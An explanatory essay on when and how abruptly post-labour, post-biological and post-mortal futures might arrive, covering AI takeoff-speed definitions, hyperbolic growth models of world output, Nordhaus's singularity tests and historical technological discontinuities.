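# Timing and continuity of transitions to post-labour, post-biological and post-mortal futures

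## What would end, and what counts as abrupt or joint

Many philosophers, economists and computer scientists expect advanced technology to bring about post-labour, post-biological and post-mortal futures. In a post-labour future, production no longer needs human work, even if some people still work. In a post-biological future, minds run mainly on non-biological hardware. These minds might be computer emulations of human brains, human minds whose living brain tissue was gradually replaced with artificial parts, or minds that were artificial from the start. In a post-mortal future, people no longer die of ageing, though accidents and violence can still kill them.

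The idea that these changes might come abruptly goes back at least to the 1950s. *The Future of Humanity*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technological progress and "some essential singularity" ahead, after which human affairs could not continue as before. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism, arguing that a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines. Writers have since disagreed about how soon, how fast and in what order the changes would come, and a fair part of the disagreement arises because they use the same words for different events.

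### Where each transition would finish

A job can survive after machines take over most of its tasks, because someone still has to do the rest. An occupation ends only when machines can do all of its tasks at a price employers prefer. *Deep Utopia* (2024), a review of Bostrom's book of the same name on the blog Bayesian Investor, describes a demanding version of this condition, in which hiring people loses its appeal once robots understand the task better, work faster and cost less than feeding a human worker.

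Labour's share of income is a different kind of threshold, because it can collapse while everyone stays employed. Suppose that machines can substitute perfectly for people and that their output grows to 99 times human output. People then produce 1% of everything. They may work as hard and earn as much in absolute terms as before, but total output would fall by only 1% if they all stopped.

"Post-labour" here means the end of any need for human work. People may keep working out of habit even when they no longer need to. John Maynard Keynes predicted about a century ago that technology would cut the working week to 15 hours, but Bostrom tells Cuthbertson in *AI and the meaning of life* that productivity rose on schedule and people mostly used it to buy more. Hammerton's (2024) academic review, *Deep Utopia*, separates the "post-work" society, where machines do virtually all occupational labour,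 from the more extreme "post-instrumental" one, where they do almost everything better than people, even conditioning your body while you sleep. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* uses the example of parenting, which could still keep people busy in a fully post-labour society.

The shift away from biological bodies has a similar range of possible thresholds. Brain implants are at most a beginning, because a person who has one still dies when the brain does. The first emulated person would be a much clearer event. A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal dynamics, not just its outward behaviour. A third possible threshold is a population of mostly non-biological minds, which might follow the first emulation very quickly. Bostrom pointed out in 2009 that copying such a mind might take minutes or hours, so the supply of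 computers would limit the population. Thirty-three doublings turn one mind into more than eight billion. If there were enough hardware and each round of copying took an hour, emulations would outnumber biological humans in about a day and a half. The world would then be post-biological as measured by the number of minds, but hardly at all as measured by the share of living people who had left their biological bodies.

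The modest outcome is that ageing slows down. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, includes a case in which medicine adds 20 years to the 40 that an average person now has left, and people then die much as they do today. In the paper's main case, people still die, but their risk of dying no longer rises with age. The mortality hazard, the chance of dying within a year, stays at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Dividing one by that hazard gives an average of roughly 1,400 further years. The median is nearer 1,000 because a minority of very long lives pulls up the average.

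Longevity escape velocity lies between these cases. It is the point at which medicine adds to people's remaining life expectancy at least as fast as passing time reduces it, and it doesn't require a cure for ageing. A woman of 75 who can expect twelve more years has reached it if, a year later, she can still expect twelve. But this depends on the rate of medical progress, which can fall. If research stalls for a decade, her remaining life expectancy starts to shrink.

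Each of these lines also has a first, a median and a last person to cross it. The first emulation could be reported on a particular day, while the median person might not move for generations, or ever. For ageing, nobody could identify the first person across at the time, because the evidence would be that person's survival over the following decades. The strict post-mortal condition depends on the last person to cross, who may live far from good hospitals. Bostrom's 2026 paper puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, so even a ten-year lag between the first and last beneficiaries could mean a vast number of deaths. Children and retired people already live without work, so for that line it is more useful to count jobs, from the first occupation to go, through the median, to the last.

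### When it starts, how long it takes, whether the trend jumps

The claim that a transition will come soon is separate from the claim that it will be sudden, as Bostrom noted in 2009, although people who make one usually make the other. Good, for example, thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his date but not against the mechanism he proposed for a sudden transition.

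A transition can also be fast without being discontinuous. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) calls a takeoff continuous if AI develops roughly as one would have guessed by extrapolating past progress, with no single project suddenly pulling far ahead of the rest. ("Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or in which its economic effects accelerate sharply.) The essay's example is GANs, a family of image-generating programs. In 2014 they made poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 the faces were nearly photorealistic. That progress was very fast, yet each paper improved only a little on the one before. By the essay's account, it included no discontinuity, meaning a sudden jump in a measured trend equal to many years of progress at the previous rate.

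*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, also uses Mount Everest to show that continuous change can be steep. No spot on the mountain's face is much higher than the spot a millimetre away, but the face is still too steep to ski down safely. In Davidson's model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

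Whether three years is slow or fast depends on the definition. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as summarised in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, calls a takeoff "slow" if it lasts decades or centuries, "moderate" if it lasts months or years, and "fast" if it lasts minutes to days. Three years is moderate on that scale, but many of Davidson's readers would have called it slow. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that people use "slow" to mean smooth while newcomers take it to mean late. Its author weakly expects a smooth takeoff to be the quicker one in calendar time.

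### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, tried to replace the adjectives with something countable. On his test, takeoff is slow, or gradual, if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Likewise an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.)

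A doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. Bostrom's 2009 essay gives the world economy's doubling time as approximately 20 years, which is about 3.5% a year. The "gradual" path therefore starts with growth at more than five times the familiar rate. In the fastest case that still counts as gradual, the one-year doubling immediately follows the four-year doubling, and output quadruples in five years instead of the 40 it would take at the familiar rate. A "gradual" transition could therefore happen well within one generation.

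Past growth in world output mostly passes this test for gradual change. AI Impacts checked historical estimates and found only two apparent exceptions, both ancient. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. A similar jump probably occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, but records from that period are sparse. The Industrial Revolution counts as gradual under this test.

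The test can classify a takeoff as fast even when the technology improves smoothly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. If the AI part starts tiny, it can grow steadily for years without visibly affecting total output, then come to dominate it. A reply in the discussion of that piece gives an example in which AI substitutes perfectly for people and triples its output every year, while human output stays constant at 1. Total output in successive years is then about 1.01, 1.04, 1.11, 1.33, 2 and 4. The last step is the first one-year doubling. Over the four years before it, output rose from 1.01 to 2, just short of doubling, and any ordinary growth in human output would close the gap. If AI output quadruples each year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces half as much as people do. In the preceding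 four years, total output has risen only from 1.00 to 1.5, so the test classifies the takeoff as fast.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, rejects Christiano's description of the fast view, in which growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published exchange, he says he expects growth to stay near 5% a year until everyone dies, with no 3,000% year in between. He grants that some precursor will always exist, since the builders of the first critical nuclear pile had an almost-critical one an hour earlier. But he denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have anything like 10% of the effect. Chimpanzees, he says, have most of the human brain's machinery but no spaceships that get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas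 developers try to make AI more useful at every stage, so its usefulness should climb more evenly.

The doubling test cannot settle the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano, because it measures only output and they disagree about how capability turns into output. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

World output is also the wrong measure for the other two transitions. A comparable test for ageing could be whether remaining life expectancy rises by half a year per year for some time before it rises by a full year per year. This kind of test doesn't work for embodiment, at least at its first finish line, because the first emulation of a person is a yes-or-no event.

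### Joint or separate

The transitions count as joint if they finish within about ten years of one another, and as separate if they finish decades apart. The same kind of milestone has to be used for each transition. Suppose machines become able to do all paid work in 2050, the first person reaches longevity escape velocity in 2055, and the last death from ageing comes in 2110. Two people who agree on all these dates could still disagree about whether the transitions are joint, because one counts first crossings and the other counts last deaths.

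Combining this distinction with the one between abrupt and gradual change gives four possibilities. "Abrupt" here means that the trend jumps, however long the whole change takes.

| | Abrupt | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | Vernor Vinge: self-improving AI transforms everything virtually overnight | Ray Kurzweil: technology in general accelerates steadily, reaching a singularity around 2045 |
| Separate | A side case in Bostrom's 2026 paper: superintelligence arrives on one date, but ageing goes unsolved and lives lengthen by 20 years | Keynes: the working week shrinks to 15 hours over a century, with no matching forecast for bodies or ageing |

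The top row follows Bostrom's 2009 reading of the two authors. The bottom row is a looser fit. Bostrom uses the 20-year case to check a calculation and does not predict it. He also concedes in a footnote that superintelligence may arrive through a spread-out process of advances and deployments rather than on a single launch date. Even if Keynes's forecast had come true, the economy would still have been well short of post-labour.

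The order can also vary. The economist Robin Hanson expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, in which case the shift away from biological bodies would come before the end of human work. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* judges this less likely than it once seemed, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading.

### Technological maturity

Some work treats all three changes as parts of a single end state, without dating it. In 2009 Bostrom proposed the Technological Completion Conjecture: if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Technological maturity is roughly the condition at the end of that process. The conjecture could be false, because some capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop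 however long anyone tried, or researchers might never get round to developing it.

Bostrom defends making such a claim by arguing that the distant future is not always harder to predict than the near future. You may have no idea where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, yet know that she will have arrived after five hours. This approach leaves out what happens along the way, so the conjecture gives no dates and no order. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it.

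Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers life after human labour has become obsolete and human nature fully malleable. Cuthbertson orders the stages from post-scarcity and post-work societies, through the post-instrumental one, to a "plastic" utopia, where people can reconfigure their bodies and minds as they like. Ageing becomes optional too. According to *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the older, "shallow" utopias had good free health care but still had sickness and death, which exist in a deep utopia only if somebody wants them. Cuthbertson puts the arrival of this future anywhere from years to millennia away.

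Critics of *Deep Utopia* have mostly asked who would live in the world it describes. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Hanson thinks it quite unlikely that creatures like us would stay rich, at peace and in control of such a world for long. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* predicts that its inhabitants would mostly be non-biological consciousnesses and other new forms of life, and that any surviving humans would want to change too. If these critics are right, production could stop needing human work, and most minds could run on machines, without people now alive ever getting the years that the post-mortal condition promises.

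## Forecasting from long-run growth

The idea of technological maturity includes no dates, so some researchers have estimated them by extending curves fitted to thousands of years of world population or economic output. Several of these curves reach infinity at a definite time, usually in the twenty-first century, which some writers take as a sign that growth could soon speed up abruptly.

The most famous of these dates has already passed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, who worked in cybernetics (the study of control and communication), published a paper in *Science* with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They took 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and fitted this formula:

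N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that population is almost inversely proportional to the time left, and doubles each time the time left halves. The day was chosen as a joke, and *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, he didn't really believe that the population would become infinite.

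At the start of 2025, 1.87 years before the predicted day, the formula gives about 96 billion people. The actual population was about 8.2 billion, and it was roughly 8.3 billion when the day came.

But the curve held up for decades. For 1960 it gives 2.8 billion people, when there were about 3 billion, and it stayed slightly too low for the next three decades. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". By then the growth rate had already fallen below the rate the formula implies. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, says that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, whereas the formula implies 1.7% for 1968 and 2.7% for 1990. Population had built up enough of a lead to stay above the curve until the 1990s. This lag probably explains why *Global Population and Carrying Capacity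 in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the divergence from the late 1970s, while *End of the world in 2026?*, which plots the totals, puts it around 2000.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

Let y be the thing that grows, such as population or output, and suppose that

dy/dt = s · y^(1+e)

where s and e are constants. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s · y^e. If e is zero, the growth rate is constant and y grows exponentially. If e is negative, growth slows as y gets larger. If e is positive, growth speeds up as y gets larger, and this is hyperbolic growth.

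To solve the equation, put all the y terms on one side, so that y^−(1+e) dy = s dt, and integrate from a starting value y₀ at time zero:

y = (y₀^(−e) − e·s·t)^(−1/e)

When e is positive, the bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at time 1/(e·s·y₀^e). Because the bracket is raised to a negative power, y grows without limit as that time approaches. The growth rate at the start is s·y₀^e, so the time left is one divided by the product of e and the current growth rate.

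Doubling times make this less mysterious. Each doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before. If e is 1 and the first doubling takes 40 years, the next ones take 20, 10, 5 and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 80 years. (In von Foerster's formula, e is 1 divided by 0.99, or about 1.01.)

Nothing physical can follow such a curve to the end, so the date is best read as the time by which the equation must have stopped holding. Growth might become enormous before then, or it might slow long before, as population growth did.

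### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed a rough explanation for their curve, that people who can communicate help one another more than they hinder one another. The economist Michael Kremer made this more precise in 1993. He assumed that each person has the same small chance each year of having an idea that raises productivity, and that everyone else can copy it for free. Twice as many people will then have twice as many ideas, so technology will improve twice as fast. He also assumed that most people live near subsistence, so that higher productivity leads to more people rather than richer people. The growth rate of population is then proportional to population, which is the case where e equals 1.

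Kremer tested this against population estimates for the million years up to 1960. Roodman (2020) reports in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that Kremer estimated e at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112.

The argument assumes that more people produce more ideas, and that the extra output from those ideas leads to more people. If extra output no longer led to extra people, the acceleration would stop even if new ideas kept coming.

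David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied the same equation to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He added random shocks, because a plague or an early invention affects all later growth. Of twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BC, one reaches infinite output by 3000 BC, while others still haven't by AD 5000. His preferred estimate of e is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median date for infinite output in the model is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

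That last number shows how little of the uncertainty these probabilities cover. They allow for random shocks and imprecise estimates of the model's constants but, as Roodman notes, not for the possibility that the model has the wrong structure.

The rule for the time left provides a quick check on the median date of 2047. With e at 0.55 and 28 years to go, output in 2019 should have been growing at about 6.5% a year. World output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7% a year. At that rate, the rule gives a date of about 2068. This ignores the shocks and a small term for depreciation, but it suggests that the median date depends heavily on growth returning quickly to a trend it has been below for decades.

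A curve that reaches infinity can still count as gradual under Christiano's test, which requires output to complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. When e is 0.55, the doubling just before the first one-year doubling takes about a year and a half, and earlier doublings take longer. Roodman's curve therefore passes easily, even though output goes from ordinary growth to infinity within a working lifetime.

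### Hanson's eras

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, interprets the same history as a few long eras, each with a roughly constant growth rate, separated by jumps in that rate. He fitted two models to world output since two million BC. The first adds four exponential curves, and the second, which he prefers, combines three and lets each transition from one kind of economy to the next be sharp or gradual.

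| Era | Doubling time, four curves added | Doubling time, Hanson's preferred fit |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed stage, from about 1730 | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next era, if past ratios hold | between 0.05 and 4 years | between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks |

The last row assumes that the next jump will multiply the growth rate by about as much as an earlier one did. At a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the economy would grow nearly seven million times larger in a year. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson describes the next doubling time as "measured in days, not years".

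The dates are much vaguer. If the industrial era lasts for as many doublings as one of the earlier eras did, the simple version gives an end date of 1963, 2032 or 2066, or 2162 based on the growth of animal brains before humans. The preferred version gives 1976, 1996 or 2072. The first two of these had already passed when he revised the paper in 2000.

The sum of four exponential curves fits the data with an average error of 1.8%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. This comparison favours the exponentials, which have eight adjustable numbers to the hyperbola's three. A better test is to fit the curves using only figures up to 1900. The four-curve version then predicts that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while Hanson's preferred version predicts only 22-fold growth. Hanson's version also implies that the economy is moving towards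 a doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 12% growth a year, but there was no sign of that between 2000 and 2019. The version that implies the more dramatic next era therefore has the worse record, and in both versions the size of the next jump is estimated from two or three earlier jumps.

Hanson's reading affects how abrupt the transition would be, as well as when it would come. Suppose that a new sector doubles every two weeks and simply adds its output to that of the old economy, which doubles every 15 years. Total output would rise by only about a fifth in the four years before its first one-year doubling, which is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. The two readings of history therefore disagree about whether the next acceleration would be gradual or sudden, even though they are fitted to much the same data.

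### How good the old data are

Choosing between them depends on growth rates before 1500, which nobody measured. Roodman calculated his first data point, world output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, by multiplying an estimated population of 4 million by $400 a year, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for subsistence. Most people lived barely above that level until about 1800, so estimates of world output before then mostly reflect estimates of population.

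Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examines the evidence for what he called the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, the claim that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He found very little support for it. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Archaeological data, including series based on radiocarbon dating, mostly didn't show a clear hyperbolic pattern, and the best-grounded series were weakly in tension with the hypothesis. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel thinks a one-off change explains this at least as well as a trend going back ten thousand years.

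Small errors in population estimates can create or destroy the trend. Typical estimates are 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,130 years after it, which looks like acceleration. If the population in AD 1 was really 255 million, one and a half times as large, the doubling times were about 1,670 and 2,030 years, and growth slowed down instead.

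Christiano accepted much of this in the discussion that followed. He agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but thought that removing them took away only one data point supporting the hyperbolic view. Growth has accelerated fairly continuously since 1500, when the records are better, and he argued that a model made of three exponentials fits that period terribly despite having more adjustable parameters.

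Roodman replied in the same discussion that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether e equals 1, when the important question is whether e is above 0. His own estimate of 0.55 still leads to infinity. The mathematics is right, but bad data also make it hard to show that e is above 0, at least for the years before 1500.

Roodman conceded more on whether growth comes in jumps. When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulated paths. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even after he had added the earlier data. All four figures since 1990 were low relative to the model's predictions. These misses would be scattered at random if the model were right, but they come in runs, which suggests that the nineteenth century broke with the past. Roodman now finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and gives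 significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past.

If growth has jumped twice, it could jump again, so the future may not be calm. *A note on historical economic growth* treats the chance of another, still faster era as the natural question for anyone who rejects the hyperbola. Roodman suggests that if each of Hanson's eras is much shorter than the last, a series of them would also lead to a singularity. But two jumps are much weaker grounds for predicting a date than a smooth trend over 12,000 years would have been.

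### The missing link since 1960

Kremer's mechanism stopped working in the twentieth century because people had fewer children as countries became richer, not because ideas ran short. Roodman cites United Nations figures showing that births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–20. More output no longer led to more people, so the second of Kremer's two links no longer held. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* replaces von Foerster's infinite population with a peak around 2030, about half a century earlier than the peak in the UN's central projection.

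The first link may have weakened too. In the growth models that *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* considers most plausible, new ideas get harder to find, so population has to grow exponentially just to keep economic growth steady. Given those models, it isn't surprising that growth hasn't increased since about 1880. The same models produce hyperbolic growth when more output leads to more people, so they can explain both the long acceleration, if it happened, and its end.

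So the long-run record supports at most a conditional forecast that growth could accelerate again if something replaced the missing people. Machines that do research are the obvious candidate. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) studies the same equation with the quality of AI software in place of population.

Roodman thinks steady growth is harder to explain than accelerating growth. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, while population growth there fell from 2.9% a year to 0.7%. Standard models produce growth this steady only if economists assume some input, usually technology or population, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. If every input depends on output, growth generally speeds up or dies away. He concludes that two centuries of steady growth might be a pause in a longer acceleration.

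Recent evidence on productivity, however, is hard to reconcile with an acceleration already under way. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, rises by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages, across countries and periods. This is the case where e equals −1 in the equation above, and it means that percentage growth slows indefinitely. The finding concerns productivity, not total output, but productivity is where the effect of new ideas should show up.

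Even people sympathetic to Roodman's model doubt its date. One participant in the discussion of *Are we approaching the singularity?* argues that the model leaves out the tendency of slow growth to persist for a few doublings, and that including it would delay the explosion by at least 20 to 40 years. The crude correction above, which moves the date to 2068, falls within that range.

### Nordhaus's tests

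In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) asks which present-day statistics would already be changing if a growth explosion were on its way. He starts from the fact that computing keeps getting cheaper while labour and raw materials don't. The effect on growth depends on how easily firms can replace labour and raw materials with computing. If they can do it easily (an elasticity of substitution above 1), they spend a growing share of their budgets on computers, and the whole economy starts to grow at the pace of computing. If they can't, labour and raw materials limit growth, and further progress in computing eventually makes no difference.

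In Nordhaus's example, the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years. The growth rate in this model rises without limit, but output never becomes infinite on any date, so he defines a singularity, for practical purposes, as growth of more than 20% a year. He applied six tests, mostly to American data ending between 2012 and 2015.

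| Expected before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | The ratio of capital to output fell slowly | Negative |
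| Information technology makes up more of the capital stock | Its share is rising | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
| Productivity outside computing speeds up, even if official figures miss gains in computing itself | No broad acceleration | Negative |

The 100-year figures come from extending current trends. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. If capital's share keeps rising at its recent rate, it would reach that level around 2100. In the version he published in 2021, Nordhaus also examines wages and the price of capital, and again finds no sign that a singularity is near.

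These results are good evidence that no explosion had begun by 2015, but weaker evidence about later decades. In the simulation, the early years look normal, so a straight line drawn through them will give too late a date. The data also predate the recent wave of AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows some more up-to-date indicators, including labour productivity and real interest rates. Real interest rates should rise if people expect to be much richer soon, because they would then see less reason to save.

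The first test may not be essential either. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), firms gather data as they produce, and the data make their machines more productive. More machines generate more data. Neither data nor capital alone can produce more than finite growth, but together they can send output to infinity in finite time, even if capital and labour aren't easy substitutes at the outset. This result is theoretical, but it means an elasticity close to 1 wouldn't rule out an explosion.

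### Labour, bodies and death

The long-run growth curves are at most evidence about how fast an economy can produce new technology, which could affect the timing of all three transitions. None of them includes a variable for whether people work, whether minds are biological or how long people live.

Output figures include everything people pay for, whether people or machines make it. World growth accelerated in the nineteenth century while nearly everyone still had to work, so acceleration alone can't show that production no longer needs human labour. One of Nordhaus's tests comes closer to showing this because it tracks capital's share of income. But even in his simulated explosion, people keep working when labour receives almost none of total income. Their wages are rising by 200% a year by year 80 because total income is growing so fast.

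Long-run growth data bear less directly on the post-biological transition. Kremer's mechanism requires only minds that have ideas and become more numerous as output grows. Minds that can be copied would fit it better than today's humans do, and Hanson has separately modelled an economy of emulated people. But data on population and output since 10,000 BC contain no information about how hard it is to scan a brain or run one on a computer. At best, they could be used to forecast growth after someone had succeeded.

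An end to death would hardly show even in population curves. Bostrom's figure of 62 million deaths a year, from all causes, is about 0.75% of the people now alive, so if nobody died, annual population growth would rise by about three quarters of a percentage point. That is smaller than the drop in growth since 1968, which has been more than one percentage point because people are having fewer children.

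## How past technologies arrived and spread

World output combines thousands of technologies, so a sudden advance in one can be invisible in the total. The histories of particular machines and materials show such jumps more clearly. They also show how long people took to put each invention to use, a delay that has often mattered more to workers than the date of the invention.

### Jumps in 38 trends

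AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for abrupt advances, and researchers added cases until 2020. They collected about ninety suggestions from friends, readers, social media and a bounty on their website, and searched Google Images for graphs with sudden bends. They then looked for measures with usable data and ended up with 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

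AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years ahead of the old trend the progress came. In its example, a technology's performance stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new device takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly broke with it.

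Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, 15 had a large jump, and only 12 (32%) had one that was both large and robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that caused these large, robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a ceramic superconductor.

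Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a sudden jump. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to about twice as powerful, or one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At the earlier rate, that further increase of about eleven doublings would have taken some 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and gets about 7,000 years.

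Early nuclear bombs didn't make explosions cheaper. In 2014 dollars, one cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, excluding development costs, while TNT itself had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. These figures are rough, and the TNT price excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb, but they suggest that a huge improvement in one property can leave the cost of a job roughly unchanged. Employers deciding whether to replace workers care mostly about the cost of getting the job done.

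Jumps of at least ten years ahead of trend were much more common in single features of products, such as the size of ships, than in other measures, averaging 4.6 per trend compared with 0.7. Deaths from syphilis in the United States fell steeply around the time penicillin arrived, but they never jumped ten years ahead of their trend. They fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using penicillin widely.

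The size of a jump can depend heavily on the curve that researchers fit to the earlier data. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any previous ship, which puts it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the growth of British warships had been closer to a hyperbola that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Ships did not keep growing along the hyperbola, and by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the Great Eastern for about forty years.

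Some jumps in performance came when steady progress crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liners averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But a non-stop crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes kept getting faster before one managed the crossing in 1919, at an average of four times the speed of the record-holding liner. An occupation could end similarly, when steadily improving machines become able to do the last task that still required people.

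### How often to expect a jump

The researchers were looking for jumps, so their 32% is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses 50 technologies that its author considers roughly random, to try to avoid this bias. Between 4 and 12 of them (8% to 24%) had a big jump. A technology that ever has such a jump has about a 1% chance of one in any given year, so the chance for a technology picked at random is between 0.08% and 0.24% a year. AI Impacts found 0.1% a year for large, robust jumps. The two estimates are surprisingly close, though both depend on personal judgements about which jumps count.

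If a trend has a 0.1% chance of a large jump each year, it has about a 3% chance of one in 30 years. Among 38 such trends, a large jump would occur about every 26 years. People who follow many technologies should therefore expect to see a dramatic jump now and then, even though one is unlikely in any particular trend.

AI might be an exception. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the arguments that it is, and finds them "uncompelling, but not decisively so". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.) Neither of the two AI trends in the main study had a ten-year jump. Progress in chess was so smooth that a program four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out. Image recognition had only two years of earlier data, so that trend is weak evidence either way.

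Progress may also speed up after a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed speed sharply, and in fourteen of those a change of speed coincided with a jump. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the ceramic superconductor of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace describes this link as a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds, a jump in AI should make people expect faster progress afterwards, rather than a return to the old pace.

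### Britain's slow revolution

A record marks when someone first did something, which may be long before it makes much difference. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month in 1858 and took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. The next working cable came eight years later. The steamship Great Eastern never filled its holds and lost money for years.

The Industrial Revolution is the largest example of this gap between invention and effect. Historians once thought that British growth took off within a few decades of the famous inventions. In 1981 Charles Feinstein used national accounts by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole to estimate that output grew by 2.7% a year in the early nineteenth century. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later revised the figures downwards. Crafts found that Deane and Cole had used an unsuitable price index to correct for inflation, and Harley argued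 that an older index of industrial production gave far too much weight to cotton, which was growing unusually fast. In *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (2019), Crafts recalculated growth with newer data and got even lower figures for the early nineteenth century.

| Growth, % a year | Feinstein, 1981 | Crafts and Harley, 1992 | Crafts, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
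| Output, about 1760–1800 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Output, about 1800–1830 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Total factor productivity, about 1760–1800 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Total factor productivity, about 1800–1830 | 1.3 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

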